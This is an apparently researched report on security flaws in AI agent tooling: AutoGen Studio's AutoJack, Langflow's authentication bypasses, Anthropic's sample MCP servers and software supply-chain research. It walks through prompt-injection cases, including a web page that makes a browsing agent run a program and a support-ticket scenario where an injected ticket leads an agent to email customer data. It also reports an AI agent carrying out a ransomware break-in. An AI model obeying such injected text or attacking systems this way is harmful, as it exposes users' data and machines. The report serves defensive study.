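Microsoft's researchers built an ordinary web summariser with AutoGen to demonstrate the attack. A user gives it an address, and the agent opens the page in a browser without a visible window. A script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio and passed it a command that opened the Windows calculator under the developer's account. An attacker would choose a more harmful program, and could plant the script's address in a comment on a legitimate news site. The developer would not have to click anything after the agent loaded the page.

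The localhost check is a conventional defence for a person's browser. If a developer visits a hostile website, the browser reports that site as the origin of the connection, and the local service refuses it. The check is based on the assumption that connections from the machine itself come from its owner. An agent that browses the web breaks this assumption because it runs on the owner's machine but acts on pages written by strangers. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy because it has legitimate access and someone without access tricks it into using that access for them.

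Microsoft doesn't explain why the check accepted the connection in its demonstration, since an agent's browser would normally also report the hostile site as the origin, wherever it runs. An agent that can run code could get past the check by using a script outside a browser, which can state any origin. The other two weaknesses don't depend on how the connection passed this check.

AutoGen Studio's documentation advises against production use, but this warning would not have protected a developer from AutoJack, which worked on the developer's own computer during prototyping, the tool's intended use. The documentation also encourages developers to run their agents' code in a Docker container. That would not have helped if AutoGen Studio itself was running outside the container, because AutoGen Studio started the program.

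The researchers reported the attack to Microsoft's Security Response Center, and the maintainers fixed the flaw before Microsoft published the details. Microsoft identifies the change as commit b047730 but doesn't date it. AutoGen Studio now keeps the command on the server under a one-time session number. MCP requests now go through the normal login check, which does nothing if the developer has left login switched off. Microsoft advises other developers to list the programs allowed to run as MCP servers, but it doesn't mention such a list in its account of the fix.

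### Whether the vulnerable code reached PyPI

Microsoft wrote that the vulnerable part was "never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release". Its researchers downloaded the current stable version, 0.4.2.2, and found no MCP code in any of its 55 Python files. By this account, only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch on GitHub were exposed.

The Hacker News, a security news site, downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. The code took its command from the request without checking who sent it. Neither build had been withdrawn, and PyPI had no fixed build to replace them. PyPI's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation was not affected.

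Package statistics support part of this. pepy.tech's *autogenstudio* page lists 0.4.3.dev2 as the latest version and dates it to 23 July 2025, so the build existed and had been public for almost eleven months when Microsoft published AutoJack. The Hacker News's inspection is the only evidence of what the build contains. PyPI also carries an older development build, 0.4.0.dev38, so Microsoft had published such builds there before.

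The two accounts are compatible if "release" means a stable release, but they conflict over Microsoft's statement that "the affected code never shipped in a published package". Microsoft's post also contradicts itself. It describes "the version on PyPI" as containing the line that skips the login check for MCP addresses, but elsewhere Microsoft reports finding no mention of those addresses in the package. The same wording appears in a copy of the post from 19 June 2026, and Microsoft had not corrected the claim by August. On this evidence, The Hacker News is probably right that the vulnerable code reached PyPI.

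Few people probably installed either pre-release. Over one recent quarter, neither was among the eight most downloaded versions of AutoGen Studio, and the eighth had about 1,700 downloads, including automated ones. But the stable version has no MCP route, so developers who wanted AutoGen Studio to start MCP servers had a reason to choose a pre-release. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News gives a CVE number for AutoJack. If there is none, tools that check installed packages against the CVE catalogue won't warn these developers.

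### The lineages compared

The table lists AutoGen and its descendants together with PALChain. "Not found" means that the public documents gave no answer.

| Software | First paper or release | Route | First commercial use | Warning about use | Published safety review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALChain | PAL paper, 2022 | LangChain's contributors rebuilt it from the paper | Not found | May be dangerous outside a sandbox | Not found |
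| AutoGen | Paper, August 2023 | Developers import it | Unnamed Microsoft products, by November 2024 | For research; evaluate safety before other uses | Not found |
| AutoGen Studio | Prototype, October 2023 | The original team developed it further | Not found | Research prototype, not for production | Not found |
| AG2 | November 2024 | Some of AutoGen's creators forked it | Not found | Not found | Not found |
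| Multi-Agent Custom Automation Engine | Not found | Imports AutoGen | Not found | For proofs of concept only | Not found |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | October 2025 | Microsoft rebuilt it from AutoGen and Semantic Kernel | Fractal's Cogentiq, by October 2025 | Labels on experimental features | Not found; Microsoft reports "hardening" |

The entries for first commercial use are weaker than they look, because AutoGen's is based on an employee's comment under a blog article and Agent Framework's on a customer's statement in a launch announcement. The last column leaves out Microsoft's work on AutoJack and Semantic Kernel because this report counts only reviews done before release as safety reviews. Microsoft's researchers looked for ways to attack the software and published detailed findings, but by then developers had been using both frameworks for more than two years.

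## Prototyping tools and sample code attacked in production

In AutoJack, researchers attacked a prototyping tool on their own machine. Criminals have attacked other people's servers running Langflow, a tool for building agents by arranging blocks on a screen. Until October 2026, Langflow by default gave every visitor administrator rights. That suited one person trying out ideas on a laptop, but people also ran Langflow on servers that strangers could reach. A related problem is that developers copied Anthropic's sample code for MCP thousands of times, and Anthropic declined to fix a flaw in it.

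### From a small company to IBM

Rodrigo Nader, a Brazilian machine-learning engineer, co-founded Logspace in 2020. The company introduced Langflow in February 2023, according to Verdantix's *IBM acquires DataStax as enterprise data moves within reach of AI everything*. Users drag ready-made blocks onto a canvas and connect them into a "flow", which might search a set of documents and pass the results to a model. The blocks are Python code, and users can write their own. A Langflow server therefore runs Python code for its users as part of normal operation, and only the login prevents strangers from running code on it too.

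DataStax, a database company, agreed to buy Logspace in April 2024. In its press release, *DataStax Acquires Langflow to Make Building Generative AI Applications 100x Easier* (TMCnet, 2024), it offered Langflow to both experienced developers and newcomers. In February 2025, IBM announced that it would buy DataStax and promised to keep supporting Langflow's open-source community (Gilbane, *IBM to acquire DataStax*, 2025). In a post that October, IBM (2025) gave 1 November as the completion date and announced that paid support for Langflow would become an "IBM Elite Support" offering. Companies rarely pay for support for software they are only experimenting with, so some customers were probably using Langflow for more than experiments.

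DataStax had also hosted a version of Langflow for its customers. Its *Langflow visual builder* page labels this version a "Tech Preview" and permits its use only for evaluation. According to the company's *Astra DB Serverless release notes*, DataStax removed it on 9 April 2026 and suggested the open-source edition instead. Customers who switched had to find a server and choose the login settings themselves.

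### A check that ran the code it was checking

When a user writes a new block, Langflow checks the code for mistakes. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could submit code for checking without logging in, and the check ran part of that code. Sunkavally (2025) disclosed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in *Unsafe at Any Speed* on 9 April 2025. Its severity score is 9.8.

The check executed function definitions. This sounds harmless, because defining a function doesn't run the code inside it. But Python works out some parts of a definition immediately, including the default values of its arguments. The following lines print a message even if nobody ever uses the function:

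```
def greet(name=print("already running")):
    return name
```

An attacker would replace the message with a system command. The attacker could send harmful code straight to the Langflow server, whereas exploiting PALChain required getting a model to write it.

According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw to its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited on 5 May 2025, and set a deadline of 26 May to apply the fix or stop using the product.

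### Why Langflow logged everyone in

Langflow had no login before version 0.5. When the developers added one, they also added a setting, on by default, that logged users in automatically. Langflow's *Sign up and Sign in* explains that with this default the software worked as it had before. A password protects very little on a developer's own computer, since nobody else can normally reach the program. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) describes the automatic login as a convenience for local development.

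In the source code of version 1.12.8, Langflow's developers wrote that the setting "should only be used in development environments", as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) points out. However, the same file switched it on by default.

They were also reluctant to disrupt existing installations. Before version 1.5, programs could send requests to Langflow without credentials. Version 1.5 could require a key, but Langflow's *API keys and authentication* page says the developers included a temporary bypass and switched it on so that users could upgrade "with no change in the authentication behavior". Version 1.6 switched the bypass off, but the visual editor still signed everyone in as a "superuser", Langflow's term for an administrator. The developers promised to change this in a future release.

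Compatibility is a good reason to leave an old installation's settings alone for a while, but a weaker reason to give new users the same defaults, since they have no existing setup to preserve. An insecure default is hard to notice because the software works immediately. It becomes dangerous when someone later gives the server a public address, a step that doesn't prompt them to check the login settings. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), from the security company CrowdSec, describes this pattern as common for Langflow servers, which often start as internal prototypes, but gives no figure for how many do.

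Langflow had other permissive defaults. Any website could send requests to a Langflow server through a visitor's browser, with the visitor's login cookies attached. AutoGen Studio did check where connections came from. According to Rankiteo's *CISA adds Langflow Vulnerability to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, CISA has also listed CVE-2025-34291, an error in how Langflow validated the origin of requests, as exploited. Langflow's protection against flows fetching pages on a company's private network was also off by default.

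Langflow warned operators in its documentation never to expose the server directly to the internet without proper security measures, and gave the settings for a safe installation. For operators who never read that page, the server worked normally but was open to anyone.

### Fixes that left the way in open

On 2 July 2026, IBM published two bulletins about automatic login. *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) explains that anyone who could reach a server with the default settings could request an administrator's access token that stayed valid for 365 days. The permissive browser settings might also have let a hostile website collect one. A company firewall might not have prevented this, because an employee's browser can reach both the website and the internal server.

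The second bulletin, IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), reports that the 2025 flaw was still exploitable. By 2026 the code check required a token, but a default server gave the administrator's token to anyone who requested it. With that one extra request, an attacker could submit code to the check, which still ran parts of function definitions. IBM lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as vulnerable, including the version that was supposed to fix CVE-2025-3248.

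IBM's fix, version 1.10.1, did not end the problem. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, writes that the earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens, but the server still issued them to anonymous visitors. In August, another IBM bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*, described a similar gap in Langflow's MCP connections, which let other AI applications use its flows as tools. Langflow's list of authentication modes that required a key omitted the default mode, "none", so under some configurations it treated callers without credentials as the administrator. IBM called this "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation".

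IBM used similar words on 28 October 2026, when it published a bulletin on four more flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. According to The Hacker News, IBM attributed one of the four to an incomplete repair of the automatic login. Two of the flaws scored 9.8 and could be exploited without an account. One let an attacker bypass the login, and the other allowed remote code execution through the MCP function that lists a server's tools. In Trent's reconstruction, an attacker would obtain an administrator's session, use the MCP tools to create a flow containing malicious Python, and have the server run the flow.

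| Published | Flaw | What an attacker without an account could do | Fixed in | On CISA's list of exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CVE-2025-3248 | Run code through the code check | 1.3.0 | Since 5 May 2025 |
| March 2026 | CVE-2026-33497 | Read files, including the key that signs login tokens | 1.7.1 | Not by 27 August 2026 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-9103 | Obtain an administrator's token | 1.10.1 | Not found |
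| July 2026 | CVE-2026-9198 | Use that token to run code through the code check | 1.10.1 | Since 4 August 2026 |
| August 2026 | Gap in MCP authentication | Act as the administrator | 1.11.2 | Not found |
| October 2026 | CVE-2026-93680 | Bypass the login | 1.13.0 | Not by 30 October 2026 |
| October 2026 | CVE-2026-110186 | Run code through MCP | 1.13.0 | Not by 30 October 2026 |

The table covers only a selection of flaws. CISA had listed six Langflow flaws by the end of August, and IBM published records for 29 more the day after the October bulletin. In several of these fixes, the developers closed one route to administrator privileges but left another open to anyone.

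It is less clear which servers the October flaws affect. A module in Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing and attacking systems, uses the login bypass to list a server's tools, but not to run code. Its author tested it on a server with automatic login switched on and gives a narrower range of affected versions than IBM. IBM doesn't say whether servers with automatic login switched off are vulnerable. As of early November, Trent knew of no confirmed attacks using these flaws.

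### Switching the default off

Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, disabled automatic login by default. The upgrade instructions help explain why this took so long. In many installations, Langflow had generated the administrator's password and never shown it to anyone. After the upgrade, operators who haven't set a new password can't get into the account that owns the flows until they temporarily turn automatic login back on.

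An operator can also upgrade and keep the old behaviour by accident. According to the current version of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* page, a configuration file that explicitly switches automatic login on overrides the new default. Switching automatic login off doesn't cancel tokens or keys the server has already issued. Someone who collected a 365-day token in June 2026 might still be able to use it the following spring, unless the operator has changed the key that signs the tokens.

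### What the attack counts measure

CrowdSec counted attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33497, a flaw in the part of Langflow that serves profile pictures. The login screen shows these pictures, so the server sends them to users who haven't logged in. Before version 1.7.1, Langflow didn't check that the requested file was in the pictures folder. An attacker could use a single request to read the key that signs login tokens, then create a valid token for any account.

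CrowdSec's network recorded 457 reports of matching requests from 19 to 30 August 2026, with a peak of 127 on 28 August. The requests came from 275 internet addresses, counted to the end of the month. CrowdSec says these were attempts and that it can't confirm whether any succeeded. There may have been fewer attackers than addresses, because 157 of the 251 addresses for which CrowdSec had details were in Amazon's Dublin data centres, where one person can rent many machines. The figures cover only computers that report to CrowdSec, most of them in Europe, so the worldwide total was presumably higher.

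GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, gave larger numbers in a post that Intruder reproduces. In one week of September 2026, it saw 3,968 connection attempts for CVE-2025-3248 and 4,770 for CVE-2026-0770, another flaw on CISA's list. These can't be added to CrowdSec's figures, because the two companies watch different machines and count different things. High counts may also show only that the attempts are easy to automate, since a scanner can try a known flaw on every address it finds, whether or not Langflow is running there.

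Individual cases provide better evidence of actual break-ins. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation, and Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September. Other posts on Intruder's page describe JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented in July 2026. An AI agent broke into a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248 and then encrypted data without a person making any decisions along the way. A fix for that flaw had been available for 15 months. The agent used more than 600 different pieces of attack code and at one point corrected a failed attempt in 31 seconds.

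In November, according to the same page, an attacker used the flaw on a decoy server run by the security company VulnCheck. The attacker targeted the keys that Langflow stores for AI services and cloud accounts, and found a way to decrypt them. A prototype with no valuable data of its own can therefore still be worth attacking if its developer has connected it to real accounts.

### Anthropic's sample SQLite server

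Anthropic published several small MCP servers to show developers how to connect agents to common software. One of them let an agent read and write an SQLite database. Anthropic labelled the code as a reference implementation that was not meant for production. It archived the server on 29 May 2025, after people had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times, according to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*.

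Trend Micro, a security company, found that the server was open to SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to give instructions to a database. The sample server built its instructions by joining pieces of text, including text from outside, so an attacker could end a value early and add their own instructions, as in the hotel search in Semantic Kernel. The standard defence, which security specialists have recommended for well over a decade, is to send the instruction and the values separately so that the database never treats a value as an instruction.

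To show what the flaw could do to an agent, Trend Micro imagined a support desk where customers submit tickets through a web form:

1. An attacker submits a ticket whose text closes the current database entry and adds a second ticket.
2. The server stores the second ticket with the status "open", as if it had already passed the checks on new tickets. Its text tells the agent to email a file of customer data to the attacker.
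3. A support agent with access to email reads the open tickets and follows the instruction.

The attacker could have put the same prompt injection in an ordinary ticket, but the SQL flaw lets them bypass any filter that checks tickets when they arrive. This was a constructed example, and Trend Micro doesn't report any real attack of this kind.

Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025, about two weeks after Anthropic archived the code. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and that the flaw was "out of scope". It planned no patch, so Trend Micro published a short one for people to add to their own copies. The patch lets the server accept values separately from the instruction, but doesn't require them to be separate. If the model writes a customer's text directly into the instruction, most of the protection is lost.

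### How much of the sample code is in products

Trend Micro wrote that many of the copies were "likely in production", but it did not name any products or measure use. The 5,000 copies are weak evidence of this, because anyone can fork a project on GitHub with one click, and many people do so to suggest a change or keep the code for later. Anthropic also kept its sample servers together in one repository, so some of the people who copied it probably wanted a different server.

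Download figures are more informative for a sister project, Anthropic's sample server for Postgres, a larger database system. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) describes an SQL flaw that let an attacker run any instruction on the server, which was supposed to permit only reading. Anthropic had retired the server in July 2025, but in August people and automated systems were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. It is unclear how many of these downloads were for products, but archiving the code had not stopped people from installing it.

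At least one company, the code-editor maker Zed Industries, had its own fork of the Postgres server. It fixed the flaw there and released the corrected version. A volunteer who maintains a copy of the SQLite server announced tests for SQL injection and, on 21 September 2025, a way to send values separately from the SQL query, in *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor. Both fixes protect only people who use those copies.

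Anthropic was still maintaining some of its other sample code, including a demonstration server for Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reported several flaws in this server. The flaws affected releases before 18 December 2025, which suggests Anthropic had issued a corrected version before the news came out.

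Langflow's owner, IBM, publishes bulletins and fixed versions, but these don't protect operators who never install the fixes, as happened with JADEPUFFER's victim. An operator can check whether a Langflow server is vulnerable by comparing its version number with IBM's list. A company whose agent contains a copy of the SQLite server has no such list, and may not know where the code came from. Trend Micro advises finding out whether anyone copied the server before 29 May 2025, and then searching the code for every use of the function `_execute_query`.

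## What research on software dependencies shows about inherited flaws

Developers inherited flaws from one another's code long before they built agents. Researchers have measured how often this happens and how long the flaws last, mostly in JavaScript and Java. LangChain, AutoGen and Langflow are mainly Python projects, so the percentages may not apply to them, but their fixes reach the software that depends on them in much the same way.

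### How far one flaw can spread

Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, and the packages those depend on in turn. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped these links among 676,539 packages in npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, up to April 2018. For each package *p*, they computed its reach, PR(*p*), which is the set of packages that depend on *p* directly or indirectly, and the reverse, ITP(*p*), which is the set of packages that a user of *p* implicitly trusts.

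Someone who installed an average npm package trusted 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, so few developers would have chosen all of the packages they trusted. Each of the 79 packages could run a script on the user's computer during installation, with the user's permissions. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others.

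Zimmermann and colleagues found that, for most of the period they studied, between 30% and 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 21.6% for a random sample of about 1.08 million packages, drawn from a 2023 list. Zimmermann and colleagues linked packages by name, while Robinson and colleagues also checked version numbers, which removes many false matches, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that npm has become safer. Robinson and colleagues also found that the seven most frequent flaws accounted for a quarter of all cases, and the top 23 for half.

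The best-known case in Java is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 that allowed remote code execution through the logging library Log4j. Google (2021) first counted 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main Java registry, or over 8% of the total. It corrected the count to just over 17,000, or about 4%, after learning that only one of two suspected components had the flaw. Even the lower figure is far above the median for flaws in Google's records, which is less than 0.1% of the registry. In the first count, Log4j was an indirect dependency for more than 80% of the affected packages, often five levels down, so many of their maintainers probably didn't know they were using it.

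### Which flagged dependencies matter

A product can depend on a flawed package without being at risk from it. Pashchenko, Plate and colleagues (2018), in *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies*, studied 10,905 versions of the 200 open-source Java libraries that the software company SAP used most. About 20% of the dependencies with known flaws were not part of the released software, for example because developers used them only for testing.

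The researchers also asked who could fix the rest. They found that a library's developers could themselves fix 82% of the flawed dependencies they shipped, nearly always by moving to a newer version. The developers had direct control over only 37%, but many of the indirect dependencies came from the same project as a direct one, so updating one would update both.

A stricter test is reachability, meaning whether the product can ever run the flawed code. *Beyond Metadata* (Ponta, Plate and Sabetta, 2018) describes Vulas, a tool SAP uses to check this. Vulas lists the functions that a flaw's fix changed and looks for the old versions of those functions in an application. It then looks for a route to them in two ways. Static analysis traces possible calls without running the program, but misses calls whose target is set only while the program runs. Dynamic analysis records the calls made during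 tests, but misses any code the tests don't run. Vulas can also start the static analysis from functions that ran during the tests. Of 390 pairs of an application and a reachable flaw, it found 32 only this way.

Flawed code was reachable in 131 of the 496 applications, or 26%. This is a share of applications, while the 20% from Pashchenko and colleagues is a share of dependencies, so the two figures can't be combined. Ponta and colleagues also warn that Vulas can't prove whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Some SAP developers had hoped it would, particularly when an update was difficult.

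Reachability is harder to establish for an agent because the model chooses which tools to call at run time. A cautious analyst would have to assume that any text the model reads could trigger a call to any of its tools. Which code is reachable can also change with little warning, for instance through one misplaced label, as in Semantic Kernel, or a newly connected MCP server.

Vulas itself began as a research prototype and became a production tool. SAP first tried it with a few development teams, then largely rewrote it before wider use. Ponta and colleagues say the rewrite was meant to make the tool more flexible and able to handle more scans, but they don't mention a security review.

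### Why old versions stay in use

Developers usually specify which versions of a dependency their software will accept. In npm, the constraint "~1.0.0" accepts small corrections such as 1.0.1 but excludes 1.1.0. The constraint "^1.0.0" also accepts 1.1.0 but excludes 2.0.0, because developers change the first number to warn that existing code may stop working.

Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018), in *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network*, used these constraints to measure how far packages fall behind. A dependency's lag is the time since the release of the earliest newer version that the constraint excludes. If an agent accepts only versions 1.0.x of a framework and version 1.1.0 comes out on 1 March, that dependency's lag on 1 June is 92 days. A package's lag is the largest lag among its dependencies.

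They applied this to 1.4 million releases of about 120,000 packages. One in four dependencies and two in five releases lagged. From 2015 onwards, lagging releases were seven to nine months behind on average. Many of the missed versions presumably had nothing to do with security. On the other hand, Decan and colleagues left out packages that nobody had updated since January 2017, and abandoned packages are likely to be further behind.

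Zerouali, Mens and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks*, studied security fixes using data from January 2020. Fixes existed for at least 90% of the vulnerable npm dependencies. But across npm and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, developers could have avoided only about a third of the flaws in their packages' direct dependencies with an update that was supposed to be compatible. For most of the others, they would have had to move to a new major version and perhaps rewrite some of their own code. Only 5.4% of the exposed packages could have removed every known flaw through compatible updates to direct dependencies. Developers may therefore put off updates because of the work involved, rather than out of carelessness.

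### How a fix travels along each route

When an integrator imports a framework as a package, a fix normally arrives in four steps:

1. Someone reports a flaw to the upstream maintainer, who corrects it and publishes a new version.
2. A vulnerability database publishes an advisory naming the package and the affected versions.
3. A scanner matches the advisory against the integrator's list of packages and sends an alert.
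4. The integrator adopts the new version, tests the product and releases an update, which customers who run the product themselves must then install.

If a product gets the framework through another library, that library's maintainer may have to adopt the fix first. Google explains that Java developers usually request an exact version, so a fix often needs a deliberate change at every level, starting with the deepest. npm developers more often accept a range of versions, so their next build can pick up the fix automatically. But many also use a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the old version then stays in place until someone regenerates the file.

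A fork interrupts the second and third steps. The advisory names the original package, so a scanner won't flag a fork published under another name. As with AG2 and AutoGen, the fork's maintainer has to notice the fix and adapt it. Users of the fork get an alert only if someone publishes a separate advisory for it.

Developers who copy a few functions leave even less of a record. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected 4,019 security-related code snippets from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They classed 1,161 as insecure, including code that accepts any security certificate and so lets an attacker impersonate a website. They then searched 1.3 million Android apps for the snippets. They found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps, or about 197,000, had at least one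 insecure snippet. Matching code doesn't prove who copied from whom, and some apps may have taken the code from elsewhere. An author who corrects a bad answer on Stack Overflow has no way to tell the people who have already copied the code.

SAP's scans suggest that companies' own software contains many altered copies of flawed libraries. Its scanner, Vulas, found about 30,000 pairs of a flaw and a library containing it. In more than half, the library was not published on Maven Central in that form, because someone had recompiled, repackaged or otherwise altered it. Scanners that rely on package names often fail on these copies. Vulas can recognise a repackaged library because it compares the code itself, but it identifies functions by their full names and would probably miss a copy in which someone had renamed them.

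When developers rebuild a design in their own code, there may be no shared code to compare. Fixing PALChain, which took its idea from PAL, could not have fixed anyone else's version of that idea. Someone has to recognise the same mistake in different code. This is evidently difficult, since Semantic Kernel's developers wrote a filter that failed in much the same way as LangChain's had two years earlier.

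The route from a reported flaw to a fix should be shortest when the original team sells the product, because the people who receive the report can correct the code. If they also host the service, they can protect every customer at once, but customers of a closed service may never learn that there was a flaw. People who still use the team's old research release depend on the team to keep maintaining it.

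### Adding up the delays

The time for which a product remains exposed after someone reports a flaw is the sum of the delays at each link. At each link, the person responsible needs *n* days to learn of the problem and *w* days to prepare, test and release the update. For three links, the total exposure is

*E* = (*n*₁ + *w*₁) + (*n*₂ + *w*₂) + (*n*₃ + *w*₃).

In a hypothetical case, a framework has a flaw, a smaller library uses the framework, and a commercial agent uses the library.

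| Link | Days to learn of it (*n*) | Days to release an update (*w*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework maintainer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Library maintainer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Maker of the agent | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Whole chain** | **24** | **36** | **60** |

Suppose the library contains a copy of the framework's code instead of importing the package. No scanner alerts its maintainer, who discovers the fix only after 180 days, while comparing the two projects. The second link then takes 190 days and the whole chain 220. If everyone worked twice as fast, the total would fall by 18 days in both cases, from 60 to 42 in the first and from 220 to 202 in the second. Most of the delay in the second case comes from the maintainer not knowing about the fix. If the maintainer never compares the projects, the library stays exposed indefinitely.

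Alerts can be slow even when they work. Robinson and colleagues found that npm advisories appeared on average about 19 days after the fix. An attacker who reads the corrected code during that time may learn of the flaw before most integrators do. That delay also excludes the period before anyone reports the flaw, which can be much longer. On average, four years and eleven months passed between the first vulnerable version of a package and the fix.

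An integrator can sometimes shorten the chain by overriding the version a library specifies. Brian Fox of Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, told Cybersecurity Dive that modern build tools make this relatively easy. But the new version has to be compatible, and the integrator has to know it uses the package. An override also can't replace code that someone has copied into another file.

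### When the update is the attack

Quick updates fix accidental flaws, but they also spread malicious code quickly. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their applications to many companies' language models through a single interface, appeared on PyPI. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list that day, relayed reports that version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts. The file would therefore have run even if the application never called LiteLLM, and reachability analysis would have wrongly suggested that such an application was safe.

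According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the script looked for cloud account credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, then encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a web address resembling the company's own. The attacker seems to have bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI.

LiteLLM believes that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its build process, according to a company statement reproduced in a university notice, METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes researchers who traced the campaign to a break-in at Trivy in February. Trivy's maker had repaired the obvious damage but left some access open to the attackers, who used credentials from each victim to reach the next.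 Academic researchers had paid little attention to attacks through build tools. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to December 2024 in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* and found only eight papers on the tools used to develop and deploy language models, compared with 218 on data, models, prompts and code.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected by the malicious release, because the image pins each dependency to an exact version. Pinning also delays security fixes, so neither pinned versions nor automatic updates are always safer. A team could wait a few days before accepting ordinary releases and install security fixes immediately, although an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

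Reviewing releases before publication would help against both accidents and attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting npm's 1,500 most depended-upon packages would cut the number of unvetted packages an average install depends on to a tenth. But if just the top 400 each published one new release, reviewers would have over 100,000 changed lines to read.

### What inventories, scanners and scorecards miss

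A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. Companies badly needed one during Log4Shell. Sonatype reported that more than 40% of downloads were still of vulnerable versions, and Fox said that many companies were "still trying to build their inventory before they start to react". A complete inventory would also have let a company check quickly for the two malicious versions of LiteLLM. But an inventory compiled from package records won't list a copied SQLite server or a design taken from a paper. The developers of the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined wrote their own loops, so an inventory would provide little information about where those designs came from.

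Dependency scanners check an inventory against published advisories, so they miss unpublished flaws. They can also produce more alerts than developers can handle. Survey respondents in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) complained of "too much noise". Figures from Pashchenko and colleagues suggest that a fifth of the alerts concern code that isn't in the product, so some of these complaints seem justified.

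An accurate security advisory may still omit how an attack could reach an agent. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing. Its advisory correctly classifies a flaw as code injection, but the classification doesn't show that an attack can go through a prompt template and model-generated text. An integrator who reads only the classification might check the web forms and overlook the documents that the agent reads.

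Project scorecards rate how well a project is run, including whether someone reviews changes and whether anyone still maintains it. Pashchenko and colleagues built a simple test for maintenance. They averaged the intervals between a library's past releases, giving recent intervals the most weight, and treated the library as halted if its next release was overdue. By this measure, 14% of the dependencies had halted. They checked 100 of these by hand and found no mistakes. A test like this would eventually flag `langchain-experimental`, the archived package that contains PALChain.

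Prana and colleagues studied 450 projects, as cited by Zerouali and colleagues, and found that more active or popular projects, and those with more experienced developers, handled flawed dependencies no better or worse than others. AutoGen Studio came from a large company with its own security researchers and still had the weaknesses behind AutoJack.

All three remedies struggle most with an unsafe design that works as its developers intended. Langflow's automatic login is an example, and IBM published a CVE entry for it only in July 2026. Until then, a scanner could have reported an up-to-date installation as free of known flaws even though any stranger could log in. To find such a problem before an attacker does, someone has to review the agent itself, because package records don't show who can reach it or what its tools can do.

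## Vulnerability databases and scans of public servers

Vulnerability databases list reported software flaws, and internet scans estimate how many servers still run a flawed version. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used both in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They collected 529 reported flaws in 77 open-source projects for building or running language-model systems, then looked for public servers running the flawed versions.

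### Mostly familiar kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues started from 567 popular GitHub projects, each with more than 1,000 stars, more than 30 issues (bug reports and requests) and an update within the past year. These rules probably excluded many research prototypes, since researchers often stop updating code once the paper is out. The team then searched public databases, security companies' reports and huntr, which pays people to find flaws in AI software. Two researchers labelled the cause of each flaw, and a third settled their disagreements.

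Of the 529 flaws, 431 (81.5%) were classed as traditional, meaning the same mistakes occur in software without a language model. The largest group, with 121 flaws, was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to reach files outside the intended folder, as with Langflow's profile pictures. Another 91 were injection flaws, and 76 were access control failures.

The remaining 98 flaws involved something particular to language models. In 28, the software loaded model files in a way that could run code hidden inside them. In 24, it used the model's output without checking it, and in 11 of these a prompt injection could lead to code injection, as in PALChain.

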